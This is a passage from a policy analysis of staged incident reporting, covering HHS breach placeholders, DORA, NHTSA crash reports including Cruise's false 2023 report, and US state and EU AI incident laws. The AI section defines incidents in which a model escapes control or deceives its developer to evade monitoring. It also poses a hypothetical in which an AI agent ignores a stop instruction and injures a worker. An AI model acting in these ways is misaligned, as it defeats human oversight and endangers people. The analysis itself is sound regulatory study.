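Investors reacted little to the amendments. In the five trading days after filing, the median change in share price was −3.9% for the 36 first filings with a price on edgar.tools' public list, and −0.2% for the 20 amendments. The amendments may have contained little that mattered to investors, or investors may have assumed the worst when they read the first filing. The first filing had most of the measurable effect on prices, so a mistake in it would have been costly to anyone who traded immediately.

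Greenberg Traurig also found that companies do not say when they learned the facts they add. Without that date, an outsider can't check whether a company met the four-day deadline. The SEC can ask for the company's internal records, but none of the general contents that Debevoise & Plimpton describe for the 13 companies' amendments would alert it to a late one. Those contents are repairs, the effects of the incident, further actions by the attacker and details of what happened.

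### Change Healthcare's count, from 500 to 192.7 million

Most facts in an incident report are hard to quantify, so it is hard to tell how much an amendment changed them. The number of people affected is an exception. Health organisations report this number to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which publishes breaches affecting 500 or more people in an online database. The table shows Change Healthcare's count over time, based on HHS's *Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Incident Frequently Asked Questions*.

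| Date | Days after 21 February 2024 | What Change Healthcare reported | Multiple of previous figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 July 2024 | 149 | 500 people affected | – |
| 22 October 2024 | 244 | About 100 million notices sent | 200,000 |
| 24 January 2025 | 338 | About 190 million people affected | 1.9 |
| 31 July 2025 | 526 | About 192.7 million people affected | 1.01 |

The revisions added about 192.7 million people in total, or 385,000 times the first figure. Nearly all the proportional increase came in October, but the next revision added 90 million people, almost as many as the October one.

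The October figure was a count of letters, not people. By January, the company had sent about 130 million letters but estimated that about 190 million people were affected, so the letter count was still about a third too low. HHS nevertheless entered the October figure in its database as the number of people affected. An archived copy of HHS's *Cases Currently Under Investigation* lists 100,000,000 "individuals affected" beside the original submission date of 19 July 2024, and no longer shows the earlier figure of 500. Someone who first looked up the breach that winter would have concluded that Change Healthcare had reported 100 million victims in July.

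A database that overwrites old figures makes companies' first reports look more accurate than they were. Running the news-and-noise test on these counts would require archived copies of the database, because the current one has only the latest figure under the earliest date.

Readers could learn from the figure of 500 only that the breach was large enough to be listed, and a lost laptop at a small clinic could be too. HHS explained on its website that the company was still determining the number, but not on the same page as the database. HHS had already opened its own investigation in March, so it did not need the report as a warning.

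Better estimates were available while the official count was still 500. Vanwyk (2024), in *A Note About 500 Breach "Markers"*, gave an estimate of a third of the American population, or roughly 110 million people. HHS tells organisations that are unsure of the number to provide an estimate, and its form has space for comments, so Change Healthcare could have entered 100 million and explained the uncertainty. HHS also says it discusses each report with the organisation and verifies its accuracy before publishing it, so the 500 apparently passed that check.

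The placeholder also distorted national statistics. HHS later counted about 241.6 million people affected by hacking and similar incidents that occurred in 2024, and Change Healthcare accounts for four fifths of that total. A total taken from the database in September 2024 would have included only 500 of the Change Healthcare victims.

### Placeholder counts across the database

Many organisations report a count of 500, as Change Healthcare did, though its later revision was unusually large. Of the 100 breaches that HHS listed for 22 June to 28 August 2026, 13 have a count of exactly 500 or 501, and all 13 were hacking incidents. Only two have a count between 502 and 600. Real counts would not cluster like that, so most of the 13 are almost certainly placeholders. Vanwyk, who writes for the health data company Bluesight, found a similar share in 2024, with 49 counts of 500 among 488 reports.

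Most organisations did not replace these figures quickly. *ENFORCEMENT How does HHS follow up on reports that 500 were affected* (DataBreaches.net, 2024) found 57 apparent placeholders among the reports filed in 2023. Four organisations had updated the number by the end of that year. Vanwyk checked the other 53 in September 2024 and found that 38, two thirds of the original 57, still had not changed nine months or more after the first report. A further 36 reports from 2019 to 2022 also still showed 500. Some of these could be genuine, but at least nine involved ransomware, where exactly 500 victims would be unlikely.

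When organisations update a placeholder, the number almost has to go up. They chose the lowest figure that HHS lists publicly, so a downward revision would mean the breach should not have been listed. HCIactive, which runs an AI-powered insurance enrolment platform, told HHS on 22 September 2025 that a breach had affected 501 people. According to HIPAA Pulse, it told Oregon's attorney general 107 days later that the number was 3,056,950, about 6,100 times as many. A reader who recognises a placeholder on the first day can expect any revision to be upward, but can't predict its size.

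Neither Vanwyk nor DataBreaches.net measured how large the revisions typically are. DataBreaches.net multiplied the 53 unrevised reports by the average size of a breach and estimated that almost ten million people were missing from the 2023 total. That is about 190,000 people per report, which is probably far too many for a typical one. Among the 87 breaches in the summer 2026 list that don't look like placeholders, the mean is about 480,000 people but the median is only 5,000, because seven breaches of more than a million people account for nearly all the victims. At 5,000 people per report, about 265,000 would be missing from the 2023 total. The true figure depends mostly on whether one or two of the 53 breaches were enormous, as Change Healthcare's was the following year.

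Good-faith estimates can be too high as well as too low. The insurer Aflac's count of people affected fell from an initial estimate of 22 million to 13 million, according to Briefly's *Top 20 Healthcare Data Breaches of 2025*. The two figures may cover different groups, since HHS counts only people whose health information was involved. Even so, an estimate of 22 million would have given readers a much better idea of the breach's size than a placeholder of 500.

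The database's yearly totals also keep rising for a long time. TechTarget's *10 largest healthcare data breaches reported to OCR in 2025* put the number of people affected in 2025 at more than 35 million. By June 2026, that total had reached 139.7 million, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Largest Healthcare Data Breaches of 2025*. Revised counts explain only part of the increase, because HHS also had a backlog to clear after it stopped posting reports for weeks during a 43-day government shutdown.

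If nobody is required to complete the count of people affected, it may never become final. In April 2026, attackers broke into Canvas, Instructure's learning platform for schools. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) found 15 public filings about the breach in four states, from Instructure and the schools that use Canvas. Only two gave confirmed counts, which totaled about 18,400 people. A Wisconsin listing repeated the attackers' claim of 275 million, although Instructure says that Canvas has a little over 30 million users. The claim could include former users, or it could be false. Of the four states, only Massachusetts requires a count, and only of its own residents, so Instructure has had no duty to give a national total.

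Privacy Rights Clearinghouse uses the largest figure in any filing about a breach, so the attackers' claim makes up about 80% of its total for the first half of 2026. This method is sensible for placeholders, since a later, larger count replaces the 500. But when a company corrects an overestimate, the statistics don't change.

### DORA's first year

DORA's fixed deadlines should prevent such long silences, at least between a firm and its supervisor. The European Supervisory Authorities, the three EU bodies that coordinate financial supervision, counted 3,383 major incidents in 2025, the first year of reporting. They left out about 15% of the incidents firms had notified, because no final report had arrived by 5 February 2026. If the 3,383 are the other 85%, about 600 incidents had no final report by then.

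Incidents late in the year can explain few of those 600, because a bank that noticed an incident on 31 December would normally have owed its final report by about 4 February, the day before the cut-off. But some firms had probably gained time by updating their intermediate reports, and others may have been preparing to reclassify their incidents as non-major. The authorities do not separate these groups from firms that were simply late. The share of late reports could also be higher than 15%, because a final report that arrived two months late but before February counts as complete.

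This is still a good result compared with the US placeholders. About 85% of the incidents had a final report within weeks of the year's end, whereas only a third of the 57 organisations that gave HHS a placeholder in 2023 had replaced it by September 2024. The comparison somewhat favours DORA, since organisations that use placeholders tend to have the hardest counts to make. DORA also covers many short outages whose causes are easy to establish, and only 10% of its incidents involved cybersecurity.

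Experience may also have helped. Banks and payment firms had reported major incidents under the EU's payment services rules since 2018, and more than three quarters of the 2025 incidents came from them. If experience matters, firms in other sectors, which were new to this kind of reporting, should have missed final reports more often. The authorities did not break the 15% down by sector, so their figures don't show whether this happened.

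They also did not publish the number of incidents that firms reclassified, which would show how often early classifications turned out to be wrong. A low rate would not necessarily be good. DORA's first report is normally due within 24 hours of awareness, when a firm may see only a modest chance that an incident is major. If firms reported all such incidents, they would have to reclassify many. A rate near zero could mean that firms classify accurately, or that they wait until they are sure and don't report incidents early when they should. To tell these apart, a supervisor would need to compare the times of detection and classification.

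The GDPR provides even less of a test because it doesn't require a final report, so a data protection authority has no date after which it can call an unfinished notification late.

The completed DORA reports had many gaps. About 15% of firms left the cost field blank and almost 40% reported no costs. Some firms entered dates instead of amounts in the field for money recovered, for example from insurers. The authorities had only basic checks during the first year and accepted about 93% of submissions. They plan automated checks in 2026, which would catch a date in a money field but not a plausible wrong number.

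### Diverted responders and unread reports

Opponents of staged reporting object that each report takes time from people who are trying to stop the incident, and that regulators may not read what they receive. NIS2 addresses the first objection in its preamble, which states that reporting should not divert resources from handling an incident. The directive still requires two reports in the first 72 hours, which are often the busiest.

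The European supervisory authorities tried to keep early reports under DORA small. According to TradeInformer's *ESAs’ first DORA incident report logs 3,383 major ICT disruptions*, they cut the reporting template from 84 fields to 59 and the first notification to seven mandatory fields. When one supplier's failure affects many firms, the supplier can in some cases file a single report for all of them, which matters because third parties caused almost a third of the incidents.

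Major incidents are also rare for most firms. The 2025 figures average 0.18 incidents per firm, or one every five and a half years, and 0.57 per bank, or one every 21 months. Three reports per incident is not much work on average, but a small insurer that fills in the form once every five years will have nobody who remembers how to do it, and its few technical staff will have to answer the questions about the outage. The burden probably falls hardest on such firms, as shorter filing deadlines did among US listed companies.

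When firms report the costs of an incident under DORA, they are supposed to include the hours their employees spend on it. The authorities suspect that many of the firms reporting zero costs left those hours out. Even correct figures would combine time spent on repairs with time spent on reports, so they could not be used to measure how much reporting diverts responders.

An amendment duty also creates extra work. Under Item 1.05, each missing fact starts another four-day deadline when the company learns it, so a company that learns five required facts on five different days may have to prepare several amendments, each with its own legal review. When a report is due at a known time, staff can collect new facts and send them together. This advantage is smaller under DORA because firms also have to update the intermediate report when the situation changes significantly.

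The second objection has better evidence, mostly from the United States. DataBreaches.net read HHS's closing statements on early breaches with a count of 500 and found none in which the department had questioned the number. It asked HHS how the department follows up on placeholders and got no answer. It then filed a freedom of information request, which had produced no substantive response either. HHS may have asked organisations about the number without saying so in the closing statements. But it had left two thirds of the 2023 placeholders unchanged, so any such questions had little effect.

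The EU shows signs of the same problem. One provider of market data services applied DORA's classification criteria differently from other firms for a prolonged period in 2025, which inflated the incident count for its whole sector. A supervisor could have corrected this early by comparing the firm's first few notifications with the thresholds. The authorities now plan to help national supervisors find overdue final reports and press firms for them.

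It is harder to say whether supervisors acted on the early notifications. Reports rose sharply in February 2025, when the euro area's payment system TARGET2 failed for about ten hours, and in April, when Spain and Portugal lost power. Supervisors did not need the reports to learn of either event, because TARGET2 is the central banks' own system and the blackout was so widespread. A fault at a little-known software supplier would be a better test, because a cluster of first reports could in principle reveal the shared cause before any one firm had found it.

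Under NIS2, the authority that receives an early warning must respond, within 24 hours where possible, with initial feedback and, if the organisation asks, advice on how to limit the damage. This gives the organisation something in return for reporting and means that someone at the authority has to read the warning. Final reports are still useful months later. The European Supervisory Authorities first used the 2025 reports in an analysis published in June 2026, and could still establish that half of the incidents came from system failures. An early warning read months late can't help firms that have already had the same fault.

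## Crash reports from automated vehicles

In 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) dropped a one-day deadline for crash reports, partly because its staff often did not follow up on the reports for several days. The deadline was part of Standing General Order 2021-01, which NHTSA issued on 29 June 2021. The order is the longest-running US federal requirement to report failures of AI-driven systems, and companies have filed thousands of reports under it.

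### Who reports and which crashes count

The order applies only to the 106 companies NHTSA currently names in it, including carmakers, suppliers of driving software and operators of driverless fleets. It does not require car owners to report crashes.

The crash-reporting rule covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving in at least some conditions, as in a robotaxi. A Level 2 driver-assistance system, such as Ford's BlueCruise, steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road. A crash can count if either kind of system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. The company does not have to decide whether the system was at fault.

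Anyone at the scene could observe most of the events that trigger a report, such as a death, a trip to hospital or an air bag going off. Companies therefore have little to debate before they report, unlike companies that must decide whether a cyber incident is material.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines "notice" of a crash as information from any source, including news stories and lawsuits, whether or not the company has verified it. An allegation is therefore enough to start the reporting period, which is not the case under the GDPR. A company that lacks some of the required facts must report what it has and explain why it cannot provide the rest.

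### From one day to five

Companies originally had to report a serious crash within one day and send an updated report on the tenth day. NHTSA (2021) wanted the first report so it could respond quickly if necessary, and the second to give companies more time to gather the same information. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) describes a first relaxation in May 2023, which gave companies five days to report less serious crashes. The third amendment, in force since 16 June 2025, extended the five-day deadline to the most serious crashes.

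| | June 2021 | May 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user involved | 1 day, update on day 10 | 1 day, update on day 10 | 5 days; a pedestrian or cyclist counts only if struck |
| Only an air bag deployment or a tow-away | 1 day, update on day 10 | 5 days | 5 days; tow-aways count only for automated driving systems |
| Other crashes of automated driving systems | Following month | Following month | Following month, with minor damage partly exempt |
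| Same crash, second company | Also reports | Also reports | Reports only if it has materially different information |

The exemption for minor damage applies when the expected cost is $1,000 or less, another vehicle was involved, and the automated vehicle did not strike anything. It mainly excludes crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary robotaxi.

NHTSA explained the longer deadline in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. To meet the one-day deadline, companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, even though NHTSA's own follow-up often began days later. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a particularly noteworthy crash, without waiting to file the form. NHTSA still wanted reports within five days because evidence might otherwise disappear.

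Some commenters had argued that the one-day deadline made inaccurate reports more likely. NHTSA mentioned this argument but gave no figures for or against it, and justified the change mainly by citing the burden on companies.

A delay does little harm if NHTSA would not have acted sooner, but this reasoning assumes that companies volunteer bad news by phone or email. NHTSA said only that "most" companies did, and the one-day deadline was most useful for those that would not have.

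NHTSA reviewed the order again in 2026 and left it unchanged. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published on 26 May, the agency rejected a request to count business days instead of calendar days. It also decided against requiring reports of near misses, because they would create extra work for companies, and against requiring independent verification, because it would delay reports. The order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the Trump administration is also developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

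NHTSA appears to read the crash reports it receives. It expects 9,574 reports a year and estimates that its analysts will spend 15 minutes on three quarters of them and an average of two hours on the rest.

### What the public data contain

NHTSA publishes the reports in spreadsheets that it updates monthly. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that an updated report keeps its original Report ID but gets a new version number. The company must complete the whole form again for each update, so a researcher can compare two versions field by field. HHS's breach database, by contrast, shows only the latest count.

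Many first reports are incomplete, with some fields marked "unknown". A carmaker may learn almost at once from the vehicle's data that an air bag went off, but not whether anyone was hurt. NHTSA's charts use the latest version of each report and leave out those that still do not identify the type of system engaged, so the charts look more complete than the first reports did. Companies have also confused the two types of system, and NHTSA is working with them to correct this.

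Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three fields as confidential business information: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative, which describes what happened before, during and after the crash. Consumer Reports (2026) objected that details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. NHTSA replied that the law requires it to protect such information, but that it would keep checking whether it could release more.

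The published dates give only the month and year. An outsider therefore usually can't check whether a company met the five-day deadline.

Before June 2025, the maker of a driving system and the operator of the vehicle often both reported the same crash. NHTSA found that these duplicates had little investigative value and sometimes caused confusion, and a researcher who missed them would count some crashes twice. A "Same Incident ID" links reports on the same crash, although it can be wrong if, for example, a company mistyped the vehicle's identification number. Duplicates were useful for studying accuracy, however, because two companies' accounts of one crash can contradict each other. Under the 2025 amendment, the second company must report only if it has materially different information, and it decides for itself whether it does.

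### How often the reports change

No published study appears to measure how much these reports change between versions. The closest figures are NHTSA's forecasts, based on past reports, of how many five-day reports will need an update.

| System | Five-day reports a year | Share needing an update | Updates a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance (Level 2) | 3,704 | 9% | 333 |
| Automated driving | 2,810 | 4% | 112 |

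These rates are much lower than for Item 1.05 filings. Crashes are over in seconds, and automated vehicles record them with several cameras and sensors, so companies should know more when they first report. But a low rate doesn't prove the first reports were accurate. The order requires a company to update a report when it receives new information in any of nine fields, but doesn't require it to look for that information. A carmaker that doesn't ask whether an injured driver survived may therefore have nothing to update.

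A researcher could use the version numbers to measure revisions by comparing the first version of each report with the last and sorting every field into three groups: unchanged, filled in after being unknown, and changed from one answer to another. The last group would contain most of the errors, along with some real developments, such as an injured person dying in hospital. One field records the highest severity of injury that anyone has alleged, so the recorded severity will tend to rise even when companies report honestly. Comparing companies would therefore be more informative than testing whether the average revision is zero.

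The 2025 deadline change also lets researchers compare first reports written within one day with those written within five. If the extra time improved the reports, those written under the five-day deadline should have fewer unknown fields. A fall in the number of changed answers would be weaker evidence, because companies no longer have to file a second report on day ten and may simply be correcting fewer mistakes. The comparison would have to be limited to serious crashes and to fields that appear on both versions of the form. Some revisions may also be missing, since a company that finds an error can ask NHTSA to replace the report.

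### Crashes that carmakers did not know about

Crashes that no company knows about are missing from the database. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated two fatal crashes in 2024 in which drivers were using Ford's BlueCruise. According to Consumer Reports, Ford learned of the first, in San Antonio, from a social media post two weeks later. NTSB (2026) found that Ford learned of the second, which happened in Philadelphia on 3 March, when the board's investigators contacted it on 4 April. Ford then filed a report.

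Ford's cars had been collecting relevant data, but the company had not designed its data programs to identify crashes it would have to report. In San Antonio, one of these programs recorded the trip until six seconds before the crash. In Philadelphia, the car started an automatic emergency call about two seconds after the impact. The call included whether the air bags and other restraints had deployed, but not whether BlueCruise was on.

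NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) concludes that the driver-assistance database probably does not reflect the full extent of such crashes. Carmakers also differ in how they learn of crashes and how many they report. A company with good monitoring may therefore look more dangerous than one that waits for customers to complain, and the order does not collect the mileage figures that would allow a fairer comparison.

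For the Philadelphia crash, when Ford received notice mattered far more than how long it then had to report. A report would have been on time 33 days after the crash under a one-day deadline, or 37 days after it under a five-day one. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require new cars with these systems to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes. Consumer Reports proposed requiring companies that can receive crash data to identify and report incidents. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, pointing out that it already covers information from any source. That definition doesn't help when a company has received no information that it recognises as indicating a crash.

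### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and she fell underneath. It stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. Fortune (2024) reports that the car had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and was trying to pull over.

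Cruise had evidence of the dragging almost immediately. According to Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024), staff and contractors took more than 100 photos and videos that night, and one worker reported a trail of blood on the street. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a settlement Cruise signed in September 2024, describes what the company then gave the agency.

| Date | Days after the crash | What Cruise gave NHTSA | Did it include the dragging? |
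|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October | 1 | Video of the crash and its aftermath | Yes |
| 3 October, later | 1 | One-day report | No |
| 11 October | 9 | Ten-day report | No |
| 3 November | 32 | Updated report | Yes |

The form's narrative was specifically supposed to include "post-crash details." In both October reports, Cruise left out everything the car did after it first stopped. NHTSA alleged that the company knew about the dragging when it filed the reports.

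Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. According to Cruise, the firm concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators in the company's oral briefings on 3 October. In those briefings, staff had played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed the car pulling forward. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) lists the causes the firm identified, including technical difficulties, failures of leadership, uncoordinated internal processes and an "us versus them" attitude.

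Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that the firm's report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. The report provides valuable detail about Cruise, but it is not an independent finding about who was responsible.

In the criminal case, Cruise admitted in November 2024 to providing a false record to NHTSA with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The admission does not directly contradict Quinn Emanuel's conclusion about intent, which concerned the oral briefings and not the written report. Cruise also had a strong incentive to settle, because prosecutors deferred the case in return for the admission, a $500,000 fine and three years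 of cooperation.

Cruise paid NHTSA a further $1.5 million under the consent order. NHTSA did not explain this figure in the order, but it can charge a separate penalty for each day of a violation. The two false reports went uncorrected for 31 and 23 days. At the current maximum of $27,874 a day, those 54 days come to about $1.51 million, so by this count the penalty was close to the maximum. California's utilities regulator fined the company another $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Cruise also lost its state permit and stopped all operations for a time, which probably cost it far more than the three fines.

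As part of its settlement with NHTSA, Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them. All four concerned low-speed crashes without severe injuries. Some of the missing details described what the driving system had done, which is the main thing NHTSA wants to learn from these reports. The consent order does not give the number of reports Cruise reviewed, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from the four.

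### Why more time would not have helped Cruise

Cruise omitted facts that it already had, so a later deadline would not have made its first report more accurate. Its second report, eight days later, omitted the same facts. Under the current five-day deadline, the first report would have been due on 7 October, between the dates of those two reports.

Haste may still have played a part. An employee with a day to file might write a short narrative, and a colleague might reuse it on day ten, especially since the second report required no additional information. But in that case, the company needed to check the second report against the video, and it could have done that without a longer deadline for the first.

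The 2025 amendment removed the ten-day report. A company in Cruise's position would now owe a second report only if it received new information, and Cruise already had the video. Cruise did not correct the omission in its required second report, and leaving out the same fact twice made an innocent explanation harder to believe.

NHTSA's case depended on when Cruise learned of the dragging. Companies had until 15 November to report new information received in October. If Cruise had first learned of the dragging on 12 October, its correction on 3 November would have come before the deadline, and the same three reports could have complied with the rules.

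The video made it much easier to tell the difference. Unlike the SEC in its cyber cases, NHTSA had received the key evidence from the company before the first written report. Handing over an unedited recording would also cause much less delay than the independent verification that NHTSA later rejected, since Cruise handed over its video within a day of the crash.

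## What AI incident rules require

Cruise had little reason to doubt that it had to report its San Francisco crash, because its car had plainly hit a pedestrian. Developers of general-purpose AI models can find it harder to decide whether an incident must be reported, because most of the new reporting duties depend on harm, and a model may escape a test environment or deceive its developer without hurting anyone.

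Three US states have passed laws requiring incident reports for "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. New York followed with the RAISE Act, whose reporting rules are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). Illinois passed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as versions of one template.

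The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties to report incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". Developers of these models can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

| Rule | Threshold | Trigger | Deadline for initial report | Content of initial report | Duty to amend | Confidentiality | Start date |
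|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | None; developer may amend | Exempt from public records law | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | Same as California | None; developer may amend | Exempt from public records law | 1 January 2027 |
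| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | Date, why it qualifies, short description | None; developer may amend | Exempt from public records law | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Likely causal link, with an outer limit from awareness | Immediately; at most 2, 10 or 15 days | May be incomplete | Complete report must follow; no date set | Goes to authorities, which must protect confidential information | 2 August 2026 formally; probably December 2027 in practice |
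| EU AI Act, Article 55, with code of practice | Serious incident; the code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code; "without undue delay" under the Act | Dates, harm, events, model involved, response | Under the code, updates every four weeks and a final report | Goes to authorities, not the public | 2 August 2025 |

The states recognise four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury. The second is harm from a "catastrophic risk". This means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, through expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the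 model's evasion of human control. The third is a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, even if no harm results.

### Whether the EU postponed Article 73

The EU postponed most of its rules for high-risk AI systems in July 2026, shortly before they were due to apply. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, part of the Digital Omnibus, they now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

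Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act, and the EU did not change that chapter's start date. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the duty probably has no practical effect before December 2027.

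A second amendment supports this reading. The Act will apply to a high-risk system put on the market before the new start date only if the company significantly changes its design after that date. A hiring tool sold in 2026 and never redesigned might therefore stay outside Article 73 permanently. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

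### What starts the deadline

The 15-day and 72-hour deadlines in the state laws start from different events. California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident. The California Legislature did not define "discovering", so it's unclear whether a developer discovers an incident when an engineer sees the first evidence or when the company concludes that the event meets the legal definition of an incident. HIPAA's rule for health data is clearer because discovery includes what an organisation would have known with reasonable diligence.

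Illinois uses a more objective test. The 72 hours start when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if nobody at the company has reached that conclusion. New York has the same test but adds an alternative deadline of 72 hours after the developer itself determines that one has occurred. A court would probably reject a developer's argument that it can choose the later deadline, because that reading would make the reasonable-belief test almost pointless.

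Suppose a warehouse tells a developer that a worker was injured after an AI agent restarted a machine. Two days later, the developer finds in its logs that the agent had ignored an instruction to stop. On day 12, engineers confirm that the restart caused the injury. The warehouse disconnected the agent at once, so nobody else is in danger.

In Illinois, the logs probably support a reasonable belief, so the report is due on day 5. New York's deadline is also day 5, or day 15 if the developer can count from its own determination. California's is day 17 if the developer discovered the incident in the logs, or day 27 if it discovered the incident when the engineers finished. The EU code allows 15 days for serious harm to health, so the report is due on day 15 if the developer learned of its model's involvement from the complaint, or day 17 if it learned from the logs. By day 5 the developer can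 describe the injury and the ignored instruction, but it cannot yet confirm the cause.

The states' 24-hour rule applies only when an event already qualifies as a "critical safety incident" and poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require harm that has already occurred, and the fourth involves a certain kind of deception by the model. A developer that learns its model is about to injure someone for the first time therefore has to report within 24 hours only if the model has also used that kind of deception. The developer reports to the appropriate authority, such as the police, and the office that collects incident reports may not receive a report until the longer deadline.

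Under Article 73, a provider must report immediately after establishing a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the harm. It must report no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the serious incident. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement of EU law or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. For a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link, and within ten days, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* (2026).

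These outer limits are less firm than they appear, because the definition of a serious incident includes causation. Suppose a provider hears on 1 March that a worker has died at a waterworks that uses its software, but does not suspect the software until 20 March. If the provider counts as aware of the serious incident from 1 March, the report was due by 11 March. If it counts as aware only from 20 March, the report is due immediately, and by 30 March at the latest.

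The time limits can also start when the "deployer", the organisation using the system, learns of the incident, but only "where applicable", and the Act does not explain when that is. If the waterworks' awareness counts, the provider could miss the deadline for reporting a death it has not heard about. If only the provider's awareness counts, the deadline could start weeks late, as it did when Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash from federal investigators.

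The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats a system as the cause of a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. Indirect harm counts, for example when a doctor relies on a system's incorrect analysis of a scan and the patient suffers. But the draft excludes incidents due to unexpected errors by users. A provider that blames an unexpected user error in the first week may therefore decide that it has nothing to report, and learn only later that its system was at fault.

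The draft deals better with uncertainty about critical infrastructure. A disruption counts only if it is irreversible, as when patient or financial records are lost and nobody can reliably restore them. An organisation may not know two days after an incident whether its backups work, but the Commission says the provider should submit an initial report anyway. SEC staff, by contrast, encouraged companies to keep incidents out of Item 1.05 filings if they had not yet decided whether those incidents were material. The Commission can tolerate some false alarms because the initial reports do not go to investors.

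### Updates and the Commission's forms

Under all three state laws, a developer "may" amend its report when it learns more. If a developer reports one injury and later discovers 40 caused by the same fault, none of the laws expressly requires it to correct the first number. The SEC's Item 1.05 is stricter because a company must at least add any required fact that was missing from its first filing.

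California and Illinois prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption can protect a developer whose first report turns out to be wrong. It is less clear whether it would protect a developer that later learns its report is wrong and does not correct it.

Article 73 allows an incomplete initial report "followed by a complete report", but sets no deadline for the complete one. By contrast, developers that sign the code of practice for general-purpose models agree to update their report at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and to send a final report, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving it. A developer can delay the final report by keeping the incident open, as a bank can under DORA, but it then has to keep sending updates.

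The European Commission's draft *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a single form on which providers tick a box for an initial report, a follow-up, a final report, or a combined initial and final report. Because the form stays the same, a regulator could compare the first and last versions field by field, as researchers can with NHTSA's crash reports. The combined option suits simple incidents, but a provider that uses it too early leaves no second report to compare.

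The form also has fields for the date of the incident, the date and time of detection, and the date on which the "manufacturer" became aware that the incident was reportable. These dates show the regulator how long the provider took to decide that the incident was reportable, which Item 1.05 filings rarely show. However, the Article 73 deadline starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so a provider that counts from the last of these dates would give itself extra time.

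The Commission published a separate form for general-purpose models on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow the code of practice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That should make it easier for a developer's lawyers to approve a specific report, although someone could still use the facts in a lawsuit.

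Article 73 helps preserve evidence for later reports. A provider must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The draft guidance gives software updates, changed log files and overwritten training data as examples. The provider doesn't have to wait for permission, so one that wants to start experimenting with fixes has a reason to report early.

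Under Article 73, the national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a first report, possibly before the provider has sent a complete one. The state offices in the US must review developers' reports, but state laws set no deadline for the review.

### Confidential reports and small fines

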